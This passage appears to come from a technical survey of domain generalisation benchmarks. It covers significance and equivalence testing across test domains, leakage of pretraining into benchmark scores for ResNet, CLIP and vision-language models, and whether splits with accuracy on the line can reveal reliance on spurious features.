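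Suppose a method beats ERM by 4, 2, 1 and 2 points on four test domains. The test considers all $2^4=16$ ways of assigning plus and minus signs to these numbers and works out the average for each. The two-sided $p$-value is the share of averages at least as far from zero as the observed one. Only the observed pattern, with four plus signs, and its mirror image, with four minus signs, are that extreme. The $p$-value is therefore

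$$\frac{2}{16}=0.125.$$

With four test domains, the lowest p-value this test can give is 0.125, however large the gains are. The minimum for $n$ domains is $2^{1-n}$, so a dataset needs at least six for the p-value to fall below 0.05. In DomainBed, only Rotated MNIST and DomainNet have that many.

HyperDG's result across the four datasets had this minimum $p$-value of 0.125, which a correction for two main comparisons raised to 0.25. The study could not have produced a significant result by this test, so the lack of one is little evidence either way on whether HyperDG is worse. A 95% interval based on the $t$ distribution runs from −3.17 to −0.04 points and just excludes zero, but it assumes that the effects on different datasets are roughly normally distributed, and four values are too few to confirm that. Gupta and Sethi had decided that the exact test would take precedence, so they do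 not claim a difference.

More random seeds would not solve the problem, because four runs tested on sketches only show how a method does on sketches. Each dataset in the study has 16 combinations of seed and test domain. If all 16 favoured one method, a test that treated them as independent would give a $p$-value of 0.00003, which would overstate the evidence. Gupta and Sethi therefore average over seeds before testing.

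The same distinction applies to CORAL's gain on Office-Home. The uncorrected $p$-value of 0.007 comes from variation between repetitions on the same four domains, so it indicates whether CORAL would probably win again in a repeat of the experiment on those domains. With the four domains as the units, the exact $p$-value is 0.125, and a $t$-test gives about 0.054. These figures are more relevant to a claim about unseen domains, but they are still approximate because the domains are not a random sample and any two of the four models share two of their three training domains.

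### Testing for equivalence

A difference that is not significant may be zero, or the experiment may have been too small to detect it. Showing that two methods perform about equally well needs a different test. The researcher first chooses a margin $\delta$, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, and then tries to reject both of these hypotheses about the true difference $\Delta$:

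$$\Delta\le-\delta\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Delta\ge\delta.$$

In the two one-sided tests procedure, rejecting both null hypotheses at the 5% level is the same as finding that the 90% confidence interval for $\Delta$ lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$.

Gupta and Sethi used an equivalence test to check whether HyperDG needs a separate scale for each training domain. Compared with one shared scale, separate scales changed accuracy by −0.27, −0.39, +0.19 and −0.05 points on the four datasets. The average change was −0.13 points, with a standard error of about 0.13 and a 90% interval from −0.43 to 0.17. The whole interval is within half a point of zero, well inside their one-point margin, so separate scales made no practical difference to the average. But the comparison of full HyperDG with ERM showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence.

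The equivalence result held for checkpoints chosen by validation, but at the last training step the interval ran from −1.13 to 0.50, slightly beyond the margin. The result applies only to the average of these four datasets, and the intervals for single datasets are wider. Gupta and Sethi chose the margin after seeing the results of an earlier version of the study, though before they had finished the added runs. If they had fixed it before any runs, the results could not have influenced their choice.

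The same calculation is useful for DomainBed. The standard error estimated above gives a 90% interval of about 0.2 to 1.6 points for CORAL's average lead over ERM, so DomainBed does not show that the two methods are within a point of each other. Many readers nonetheless take its results to mean that all the methods are equally good.

### Reporting every test domain

Song and colleagues argue that average accuracy can overstate how well a method generalises, because high scores on test domains that resemble the training domains can hide low scores on the others. They also report the standard deviation of accuracy across test domains. On PACS it is 7.0 points for ERM and 5.2 for DGSAM. Averaged over five datasets, it is 11.4 for ERM and 10.3 for DGSAM.

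However, a smaller spread is not always better. Among the methods listed for DomainNet, V-REx has the smallest spread, 15.0 points, but also the lowest average accuracy, 33.6%, and it does badly on easy domains as well as hard ones. DGSAM's spread on DomainNet is slightly larger than ERM's, 19.4 points against 19.1, although its average accuracy is 3.2 points higher. Much of the spread reflects how difficult the domains are. On VLCS, every method scores at least 97% on Caltech-101 and less than 70% on LabelMe, so every method has a standard deviation between 11 and 14 points.

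The difference from ERM on each test domain is more informative, because a hard domain lowers both scores. On PACS, DGSAM gained 4.2 points on art paintings, 4.0 on cartoons and 4.2 on sketches, and lost 0.3 on photographs, where ERM already scored 97.2%. DGSAM therefore improved the weakest domains, which neither its average nor its standard deviation could show alone. The lowest score on any test domain is also worth reporting, because someone deploying a model cannot choose an easy domain. On PACS, this score rose from 79.3% with ERM to 83.5% with DGSAM.

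## Separating generalisation from pretraining

A ResNet-50 fine-tuned with ERM on the paintings, cartoons and sketches in PACS correctly classifies 97.2% of the photographs. The model had already trained on ImageNet, whose classes include dogs, elephants and guitars, so it had seen many similar pictures before fine-tuning. Its score on photographs may therefore not reflect generalisation from artwork alone.

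Almost every score on these benchmarks starts from pretrained weights, so it reflects both what the model learned from the training domains and what it learned in pretraining. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports a case where pretraining seems to account for nearly all of the score. With PACS photographs as the test domain and a fine-tuned ResNet-18, ERM scored 95.1%, IRM 95.2% and the paper's own method 95.0%. According to the paper, the pretrained network is already close to its ceiling on images like those in ImageNet, so the training objective hardly matters.

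### Linear probing against fine-tuning

Yu and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing two ways of training the same ResNet-50. Linear probing trains only the last layer on frozen pretrained features, so it can learn only how those features relate to the classes in the training domains. Fine-tuning trains the whole network and can learn new features. With enough relevant training data, fine-tuning should do better.

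Fine-tuning did worse than linear probing on Office-Home, scoring 65.5% against 67.9%. It did much better on PACS, scoring 85.3% against 67.3%, but the two methods were almost level on photographs (97.4% and 97.7%).

Yu and colleagues then measured how far some of the test domains are from ImageNet, using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). This measure passes two sets of images through a standard network called Inception and compares the means $\mu$ and covariance matrices $C$ of the resulting features:

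$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(C_1+C_2-2(C_1C_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

$\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance is zero when both the means and the covariances match.

| Test domain | FID from ImageNet | Linear probing | Fine-tuning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, real | 57.0 | 79.7 | 75.7 | +4.0 |
| Office-Home, art | 62.2 | 64.0 | 61.1 | +2.9 |
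| Office-Home, product | 78.3 | 77.7 | 73.9 | +3.8 |
| Office-Home, clipart | 92.3 | 50.3 | 51.1 | −0.8 |
| PACS, art paintings | 128.1 | 71.8 | 86.1 | −14.3 |
| PACS, cartoons | 148.5 | 53.8 | 80.4 | −26.6 |
| PACS, sketches | 209.7 | 45.9 | 77.1 | −31.2 |

The further a domain is from ImageNet, the worse linear probing does relative to fine-tuning. The only exceptions to this ordering are Office-Home's art and product domains. Freezing more layers also raised accuracy on several test domains that resemble ImageNet, including the photographs in Office-Home and DomainNet.

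Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that information about the test domain leaks through the pretrained weights. If a model does better by learning less from the training domains, its accuracy probably comes mostly from pretraining. A new method could then beat ERM just by preserving more of the pretrained features, even if it learned nothing about what the training domains have in common.

VLCS fits the pattern less well. All its images are photographs, yet fine-tuning scored slightly higher on average (77.1% against 76.0%) because it did much better on the LabelMe collection. Resemblance to ImageNet is therefore not the only influence. The amount of training data may also matter, since Office-Home has far fewer images per class than PACS, and training fewer weights tends to work better on small datasets.

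### How fine-tuning can damage good features

Linear probing may also succeed because it leaves the pretrained features unchanged. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) shows that fine-tuning can spoil features that would have worked on the test domain. Fine-tuning adjusts features along the directions in which the training data vary but not along others, so the adjusted and unadjusted parts no longer match.

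Two inputs are enough to show how this happens. Suppose the true label is $y=x_1+x_2$, the pretrained network already computes the ideal feature $x_1+x_2$, and $x_2$ is zero in all the training data. A linear probe learns to multiply the feature by 1 and is then right for every input. Fine-tuning learns a multiplier $v$ but can also change the feature itself, $b_1x_1+b_2x_2$, which starts with $b_1=b_2=1$. Because $x_2$ is always zero, $b_2$ never changes. If $v$ starts at zero, gradient descent with very small steps keeps $b_1^2-v^2=1$ and stops when $vb_1=1$. That gives $b_1\approx1.27$ and $v\approx0.79$, so the final predictor is

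$$x_1+0.79\,x_2.$$

It makes no errors on the training data but is wrong whenever $x_2$ is not zero.

Kumar and colleagues found the same trade-off in neural networks on ten distribution shifts. Fine-tuning was more accurate in-distribution, at 85.1% against 82.9% for linear probing, but less accurate out-of-distribution, at 59.3% against 66.2%. Training the last layer first and then fine-tuning the whole network did better than either method, with 85.7% in-distribution and 68.9% out-of-distribution. With this method, $v$ in the example above would start at 1 and the training error would already be zero, so fine-tuning would change nothing.

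The distortion explanation is compatible with leakage. It assumes good pretrained features, which Kumar and colleagues suggest can come from pretraining data that cover both the training and the test distribution. Pretraining on similar images would make the features good, and fine-tuning would then distort them. Under either explanation, much of the test accuracy comes from pretraining. But the distortion explanation makes linear probing a less reliable test for leakage, because its advantage over fine-tuning also depends on how good the features are.

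### Rankings with other starting weights

To reduce leakage, Yu and colleagues recommend training from scratch or starting from self-supervised weights, which come from training on images without class labels. MoCo, for example, trains a network to recognise that two altered versions of a picture come from the same original. With self-supervised weights, linear probing lost its advantage on Office-Home:

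| Starting weights | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, ResNet-18 | 62.3 | 58.5 |
| Supervised, ResNet-50 | 67.9 | 65.5 |
| Supervised, vision transformer | 74.1 | 73.5 |
| MoCo-v2, ResNet-50 | 43.4 | 57.3 |
| SimCLR-v2, ResNet-50 | 7.5 | 53.8 |
| MoCo-v3, vision transformer | 61.0 | 68.0 |

Yu and colleagues take this as a sign of less leakage, but weaker features would have the same effect. A linear probe on SimCLR-v2 features classifies only 7.5% of images correctly, so those features are a poor basis for any linear classifier. Kumar and colleagues saw a similar reversal on Living-17, a dataset of animal photographs whose test images show different species or breeds from the training images. With good self-supervised weights, linear probing scored 82.2% and fine-tuning 77.8%, but with a weaker set linear probing scored 66% and fine-tuning 71%. Self-supervised training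 on ImageNet also uses the same photographs as supervised training, so it removes the labels but not the resemblance between those photographs and the test images.

Training from scratch avoids both problems, but only two of the datasets that Yu and colleagues used, DomainNet and NICO++, are large enough for it. Their main new leaderboards therefore use self-supervised weights. The table gives average accuracy over five datasets, with ranks in brackets. Fishr, which DomainBed's original comparison did not include, matches the variance of gradients across the training domains.

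| Algorithm | Supervised, ResNet-50 | MoCo-v2, ResNet-50 | MoCo-v3, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 72.9 (1) | 69.0 (1) | 73.8 (1) |
| CORAL | 70.9 (2) | 67.8 (3) | 71.9 (3) |
| Fishr | 70.2 (3) | 65.4 (8) | 71.8 (6) |
| Style-agnostic networks | 70.2 (4) | 65.2 (9) | 71.2 (9) |
| Mixup | 69.6 (5) | 66.3 (4) | 71.9 (4) |
| ERM | 69.6 (6) | 65.7 (6) | 71.8 (5) |
| Representation self-challenging | 69.0 (7) | 67.9 (2) | 72.0 (2) |
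| Group DRO | 67.6 (8) | 64.9 (10) | 71.3 (8) |
| IRM | 67.5 (9) | 65.5 (7) | 71.6 (7) |
| MMD | 65.8 (10) | 65.9 (5) | 67.0 (10) |

Fishr and style-agnostic networks beat ERM when starting from supervised weights but not from MoCo-v2 weights, and representation self-challenging moved from seventh place to second. The score differences behind these changes are small. With MoCo-v3, the methods ranked second to ninth are within 0.8 points of each other, and representation self-challenging leads ERM by 0.2 points.

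Besides their starting weights, the new leaderboards differ from the old in the size of the hyperparameter search, the length of training and the number of test domains. Yu and colleagues also lowered the range of penalty weights for MMD, because its training loss would not fall otherwise. MMD's score on DomainNet then rose from 23.4% to 39.3%, which accounts for its move from tenth place to fifth with MoCo-v2.

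Yu and colleagues argue that self-supervised weights can substitute for training from scratch. The ranking of the ten algorithms trained from scratch had a correlation of 0.576 with their ranking using MoCo-v2 weights and 0.600 using MoCo-v3 weights, but only 0.261 using supervised weights. The higher correlations for self-supervised weights support the argument, but with ten algorithms a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, and none of these does.

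### Splitting the test images by what CLIP has learned

Many recent methods start from CLIP, which was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images, far more than ImageNet contains. CLIP consists of an image network $f_I$ and a text network $f_T$, trained so that an image and its caption get similar feature vectors. It can classify an image zero-shot (without further training) by choosing the class whose description, such as "a photo of a dog", has the feature vector most similar to the image's.

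In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) tested whether a fine-tuned CLIP model does better on test images that closely resemble a picture in the pretraining data. They measured each test image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images, and found that this similarity predicted accuracy only weakly.

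Their alignment hypothesis predicted accuracy much better. It states that a fine-tuned model will do well on an image if the original CLIP already matched that image $I$ with the text of its correct label $T$. The alignment score is the cosine similarity of the two feature vectors before fine-tuning:

$$A(I,T)=\frac{f_I(I)\cdot f_T(T)}{\|f_I(I)\|\,\|f_T(T)\|}.$$

Accuracy after fine-tuning ranged from almost zero for images with low scores to almost perfect for those with high scores.

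Teterwak and colleagues used the score to split the test images from five DomainBed datasets. They discarded images that scored below 0.15, because many had wrong labels, and those above 0.4, because many contained the class name as written text. The lower cutoff removed 12.4% of VLCS and 7.6% of DomainNet. They called the remaining images "in-pretraining" if they scored above 0.21 and "out-of-pretraining" if below. They acknowledge that this threshold is somewhat subjective. They split only the test images and trained models on the full datasets.

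| Method | In-pretraining | Out-of-pretraining | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 | 65.5 |
| CORAL | 70.6 | 45.8 | 65.0 |
| SWAD | 78.6 | 51.1 | 72.2 |
| MIRO | 81.7 | 52.4 | 75.0 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 | 78.1 |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 84.1 | 57.2 | 77.7 |
| Reference model, trained on all domains | 91.0 | 75.8 | 86.8 |

MIRO keeps a network's features close to the pretrained ones, and CLIPood keeps both its weights and its outputs close to CLIP's. CLIPood closes about two-thirds of the gap between ERM and the reference model on in-pretraining images, and about a third on out-of-pretraining images. The latter is still a substantial gain of ten points over ERM, so the results do not support the stronger claim that these methods help only where CLIP already did well.

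The names of the two groups are also misleading. A low score means CLIP matched the image poorly with its label, which can happen because the image is unusual, blurred or ambiguous, even if pretraining included similar ones. The reference model trained on labelled images from the test domain and still scored 15 points lower on the out-of-pretraining group, so those images are harder in themselves. That difficulty could account for roughly half of CLIPood's 28-point drop.

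Terra Incognita is the clearest case of a failure that image difficulty cannot explain. On its out-of-pretraining images, the reference model, which had trained on images from the same camera, scored 83.2%, while CLIPood scored 19.9% and ERM 16.5%. CLIP's pretraining and images from three other cameras were not enough for CLIPood or ERM to recognise most of the animals.

### Training CLIP without drawings

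The alignment score describes what CLIP learned but cannot show what would happen if a style had been missing from the pretraining data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training CLIP from scratch on data that excluded drawings, paintings and other renditions.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues distinguish sample contamination, where the pretraining data contains test images or near-copies of them, from domain contamination, where it contains other images in the same style or setting. Earlier researchers had removed near-copies of several test sets from CLIP's training data and found that CLIP still did well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate that at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, such as sketches, so a model tested on a sketch of a giraffe could still have learned from millions of other sketches.

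To remove the whole style, they took these steps:

1. They started from a version of LAION-400M without duplicates, which has about 200 million images.
2. They labelled 19,000 of these images as natural, rendition or ambiguous. An image with fine, realistic texture counted as natural, and one with flat or simplified texture as a rendition.
3. They trained classifiers on part of this sample to recognise the two styles, and set the confidence thresholds so that 98% of the images selected from a validation set were correct.
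4. They applied the classifiers to the full collection, which gave 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. Most of the rest did not meet either threshold, and they left it out.

They then trained CLIP on different sets of 57 million images and tested it zero-shot on cleaned versions of ImageNet and DomainNet test sets.

| Pretraining images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
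|---|---|---|
| 57 million natural | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million natural and 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 57 million chosen at random | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and made almost no difference on natural images. Because the total number of images stayed the same, the size of the training set cannot explain the change. Leaving out renditions reduced accuracy by a similar amount for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same for larger sets, though their experiments do not reach the scale of the biggest CLIP models.

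A model that had seen practically no renditions still classified 17.8% of them correctly, in test sets with hundreds of classes. Models with more natural images in their training data also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. CLIP therefore transfers some knowledge from photographs to drawings, but most of its usual accuracy on drawings depends on training on drawings. This makes high accuracy on DomainNet's sketches weaker evidence that a CLIP-based method generalises, even if fine-tuning included no sketches.

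### Harder shifts and forgotten domains

Few researchers have the compute to retrain a large model for every test domain. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried two approaches that need less. In the first, they fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets. They scored how much each dataset differs from ImageNet by averaging a measure of how unfamiliar its images are and a measure of how far its class names differ from ImageNet's. Fine-tuning tended to help less, or do more harm, on datasets with higher scores (correlation −0.756).

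Most of that relationship comes from the class names. The correlation was −0.608 for the class-name measure alone and only −0.099 for the image measure alone. The experiment therefore mainly shows that fine-tuning on ImageNet helps little with unfamiliar classes. DomainBed keeps the classes fixed, so it tests a different problem.

The second approach was to make CLIP unlearn DomainNet. Son and colleagues trained a discriminator to distinguish DomainNet images from random noise, and trained CLIP's image network to make the discriminator fail, much as DANN hides an image's domain. They simultaneously trained on 595,000 captioned images to preserve CLIP's other abilities. Zero-shot accuracy fell from 64.3% to 53.0% on DomainNet's clipart, from 57.9% to 45.5% on its sketches and from 12.1% to 0.3% on its quickdraw images.

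After unlearning, the model still recognised nearly half the sketches, and its average on the 33 datasets other than DomainNet fell from 51.1% to 45.5%. Unlearning is a rough substitute for pretraining without a domain, because it removes only some of what the model learned about that domain and also weakens the model generally.

Son and colleagues then fine-tuned the weakened model on ImageNet. MIRO scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet itself (74.1% against 69.8%) but much lower on ImageNet-R, a test set of renditions (33.2% against 52.6%). This would be expected if preserving pretrained features helps only when those features suit the test domain. But MIRO also used a new linear classifier, while ordinary fine-tuning kept CLIP's text network, so the classifier may explain part of the difference.

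The paper's own method, CLIP-DCA, trains one output to recognise style and another to recognise the class, and penalises correlation between the two. It scored 62.2% on ImageNet-R, almost ten points above ordinary fine-tuning. About half of this lead comes from the 595,000 extra captioned images CLIP-DCA trained on, since ordinary fine-tuning with the same images scored 57.5%.

### Vision-language models on the same datasets

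Results from 2026 show how well a model can now score on DomainBed without using the training domains. *SHED* (Gan and Wei, 2026) compares zero-shot CLIP with CLIP after ERM and after the paper's own method, which subtracts each domain's average feature vector to remove its style. *Reasoning-Driven Multimodal LLMs for Domain Generalization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests two models that answer questions about images, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model InternVL3-8B. The paper's method, RD-MLDG, fine-tunes InternVL3 on each image's label and on written reasoning about the image.

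| Model | Training on the other domains | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 96.2 | 81.7 | 82.0 | 33.4 |
| CLIP | ERM | 96.1 | 83.0 | 83.3 | 60.9 |
| CLIP | SHED | 97.6 | 85.4 | 87.7 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | None | 97.8 | 85.4 | 90.1 | 60.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | None | 96.3 | 85.7 | 85.1 | 46.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | RD-MLDG | 98.1 | 87.0 | 91.7 | 70.7 |

Training CLIP with ERM did not improve on its zero-shot accuracy on PACS. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored higher there without any training on the benchmark than SHED did after training on three labelled domains. PACS is therefore no longer much use for measuring learning from several domains when the backbone is a model of this kind. Terra Incognita is still useful for this, because zero-shot CLIP scored lower there than DomainBed's ERM with a ResNet-50, and training on the other three cameras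 raised CLIP's accuracy by 27.5 points.

Most of RD-MLDG's gain on Terra Incognita came from ordinary fine-tuning. InternVL3-8B's score rose from 46.8% to 66.7% when Xu and colleagues fine-tuned it on labels alone, and RD-MLDG added another four points. GPT-4o generated the reasoning texts for the method's first stage, so RD-MLDG also draws on some of what a second model learned in pretraining.

Zero-shot accuracy can also understate what pretraining supplied. The smaller InternVL3-2B scored 0.2% on Terra Incognita before fine-tuning because it failed to follow the instructions. After fine-tuning on labels, it scored 66.5%, level with the larger model.

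Some methods no longer use the training domains. *Zero-Shot Domain Generalization via Domain Prompt Learning* (2026) reports scores on PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and DomainNet for a CLIP-based method that uses no images from the training domains. These scores may help someone choose a classifier, but they cannot measure how well a method learns from several domains.

Even the ERM baseline depends on how researchers handle the pretrained model. On the same five datasets, ERM with CLIP averages 76.7% in Gan and Wei's paper and 65.5% in Teterwak and colleagues'. CLIPood scores about the same in both (78.6% and 78.1%), so its lead over ERM is 1.9 points in the first and 12.6 in the second. Gan and Wei keep CLIP's text features as the classifier, which may protect the image features during fine-tuning. Training the last layer first raised Teterwak and colleagues' ERM score only to 66.3%, so poor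 initialisation of that layer is probably not the main cause of their lower baseline. Differences in the pretrained weights or learning rates could also contribute.

Vision-language models can lose their advantage on data unlike typical web images. Dong and colleagues tested five of these models on kitchen actions filmed from the cook's point of view. The best scored 39.7%, compared with 59.8% for ERM trained on video and sound from other kitchens.

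### When pretraining belongs in the score

People who deploy classifiers normally start from the best pretrained model available, and care more about how well the classifier works than about how much of its performance comes from pretraining. Yu and colleagues likewise recommend the strongest possible pretrained weights for anyone seeking the highest test performance, and weaker ones only for comparing how well methods generalise from training to test domains. A score that includes the effect of pretraining is therefore the relevant one for practitioners, since training from scratch to avoid leakage would measure a system they don't intend to use.

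The objection applies when a paper credits the whole score to its method. Gan and Wei report both a zero-shot score and an ERM baseline, so readers can separate the effect of SHED from the effects of pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning. On PACS, SHED's 97.6% is only 1.4 points above zero-shot CLIP. On Terra Incognita, ERM scored 27.5 points above zero-shot CLIP, and SHED added another 1.6.

A practitioner also has to consider whether pretraining covers the new domain as well as it covers the benchmark's domains. Cartoons and product pictures are common on the web, so a high score on PACS or Office-Home is a reasonable guide for a shop that wants to sort catalogue images. Such a score is a poor guide for a hospital that stains tissue in an unusual way, or for a factory that diagnoses motors from vibration signals, which the vision-language models in Dong and colleagues' comparison cannot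 take as input.

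## Checking whether the split tests reliance on spurious features

A model can score well on an unseen domain while relying on a spurious feature, as long as that feature still predicts the label there. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a medical dataset in which X-rays of collapsed lungs often showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. A network trained on these images learned to rely on the tube. Holding out one hospital would probably not expose the problem, because other hospitals also treat collapsed lungs with chest tubes. The network would fail on untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

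A test domain can therefore look new without penalising models that rely on the features invariant-learning methods are meant to avoid. If DomainBed's test domains are like this, ERM's strong scores on them are weak evidence of whether those methods work. One way to check a split is to compare many models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracies.

### Accuracy on the line

Accuracy on the line is the pattern in which models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy. Researchers first saw it when they rebuilt the test sets of well-known image collections. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, showed that it also occurs with larger shifts, including two from WILDS. They used more than 3,000 trained models and three steps:

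1. Train many models on the same distribution, varying the architecture, hyperparameters, amount of data and length of training.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on new examples from the training distribution and on examples from the shifted one.
3. Plot each model as a point, with one accuracy on each axis, and fit a straight line.

They rescale both axes with the probit transform $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. It maps an accuracy of 50% to 0, 84.1% to 1 and 97.7% to 2. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a straight-line relation between raw accuracies must end, whereas probit values have no upper limit. The fits were much closer on this scale.

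$R^2$ is the share of the variation in one quantity, here out-of-distribution accuracy, that a straight-line relationship with another, here in-distribution accuracy, accounts for. For satellite images it was 0.984 across 162 models. For camera traps it was 0.881 among models pretrained on ImageNet and 0.536 among models trained from scratch. Changing the hyperparameters or the length of training generally moved a model along the line. Out-of-distribution accuracy was still lower than in-distribution accuracy, often by a lot, but one could predict it from in-distribution accuracy.

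Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line can arise. The label $y$ is $-1$ or $1$, and the inputs are Gaussian in $d$ dimensions with mean $y\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. In the new domain the mean becomes $y(\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and the standard deviation becomes $\gamma\sigma$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a linear classifier $\theta$ that does not depend on $\Delta$ satisfies

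$$\left|\Phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{out}}(\theta)\big)-\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{in}}(\theta)\big)\right|\le\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}.$$

With 10,000 dimensions, $\beta=\gamma\sigma$ and $\delta=0.05$, the right-hand side is less than 0.03, so the points lie almost exactly on a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. A random direction in so many dimensions is nearly at right angles to any classifier's weights, so the shift affects all the classifiers in much the same way. The result does not hold if the shift is aimed at features that the classifiers use, as when a spurious feature's correlation with the label reverses.

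For some of the shifts that Miller and colleagues tested, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy were not linearly related. On tumour tissue from Camelyon17, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation, though strong data augmentation reduced it. The linear fit was also poor when Gaussian noise was added to small photographs, with an $R^2$ of 0.44. When the noise had the same covariance as the photographs, $R^2$ rose to 0.93.

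### When a split penalises a spurious feature

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that a strong linear correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy is a warning sign that a split may be misspecified. They call a split well-specified if it can reveal reliance on spurious features. On such a split, the best predictor for the training distribution does worse on the test domain than the best invariant predictor. For this to happen, according to an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, the spurious correlation has to reverse in the test domain or become sufficiently weak compared with the noise.

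An example with two features shows how weak a spurious correlation must be in the test domain for the split to test reliance on it. Suppose a classifier tells coyotes ($y=1$) from bobcats ($y=-1$), which are equally common, using a score for the animal's shape and a score for the background. Given the species, the scores are independent Gaussians with variance 1. The shape score has mean $0.9y$ at every camera. The background score has mean $1.2y$ at the training cameras and $1.2my$ at the test camera, so $m$ is the share of the background's signal that remains there.

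A classifier predicts "coyote" when $a\times\text{shape}+b\times\text{background}$ is positive, with the weights scaled so that $a^2+b^2=1$. Its accuracies are

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{in}}=\Phi(0.9a+1.2b),\qquad \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{out}}=\Phi(0.9a+1.2mb).$$

The best classifier for the training cameras has $a=0.6$ and $b=0.8$ and is right 93.3% of the time there. The best invariant classifier uses shape alone and is right 81.6% of the time everywhere.

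| Signal left in the background, $m$ | Best training classifier at the test camera | Shape alone at the test camera | Well-specified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 93.3% | 81.6% | No |
| 0.5 | 84.6% | 81.6% | No |
| 0.375 | 81.6% | 81.6% | Borderline |
| 0 (no signal) | 70.5% | 81.6% | Yes |
| −1 (reversed) | 33.7% | 81.6% | Yes |

When the background loses half its signal, the best training classifier's accuracy falls by almost nine points, but it still beats the classifier that ignores the background. A drop in accuracy at a new camera therefore does not show that a split is well-specified. In this model the split is well-specified when

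$$m<\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{1+r^2}},$$

where $r$ is the strength of the spurious signal divided by that of the invariant one, here $1.2/0.9$. The right-hand side is always between 0 and 0.5. The spurious feature must therefore lose more than half its signal, and losing all of it is always enough.

If accuracy on the line held exactly, and every possible model lay on a line with a positive slope, the model with the highest in-distribution accuracy would also have the highest out-of-distribution accuracy. No invariant predictor could then beat it out of distribution, so the split could not be well-specified. In the example, all the classifiers lie on one line only if $m=1$, when the background has not changed. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues conclude that a well-specified split should not show a strong positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy.

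The effect of a spurious feature is easy to see when its correlation with the label reverses completely between training and testing. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a task in which colour agrees with the label with probability $p$ in training and $1-p$ in testing. As $p$ increased from 0.5 to 0.98, ERM's training accuracy rose towards 99% and its test accuracy fell to 14%. A predictor that used only shape stayed near 85% on both.

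Whether a split is well-specified depends on the training domains as well as the test domain. In Colored MNIST, the split that tests on the 10% domain is well-specified, because the best training predictor follows colour and scores 10% there, while the shape rule scores 75%. The other two splits are not, because the shape rule is the best training predictor. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that when a third training domain was added in which colour agreed with the label 70% of the time, standard methods still did much worse on the 10% domain than on the others. When colour agreed only 20% of the time in the added domain, the gap was far smaller. Average agreement across the training domains is 80% in the first case and 63% in the second, and colour predicts the label better than shape only when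 average agreement is above 75%.

### Which benchmarks fail the check

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues applied their conditions to datasets from DomainBed and WILDS and found accuracy on the line in most of them. By their standard, these benchmarks cannot show whether removing spurious correlations helps.

The correlations below come from *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), a related study with the same lead author. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, from older networks such as AlexNet to recent vision transformers. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the probit accuracies follow a straight line. The Spearman correlation uses only the models' rankings, so a few extreme models affect it less.

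| Dataset | Test domain | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Hospital 4 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| CivilComments | Comments about certain demographic groups | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| VLCS | LabelMe | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Terra Incognita | Camera location 46 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Chest X-rays | One hospital's collection (MIMIC-CXR) | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| PACS | Sketches | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital 5 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

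All seven splits have a strong positive Pearson correlation and would fail the check. The $R^2$ values reported by Miller and colleagues correspond to correlations of about 0.99 for satellite images and 0.94 for camera traps with pretrained models, so both would also fail. The 10% split of Colored MNIST should pass, given its construction.

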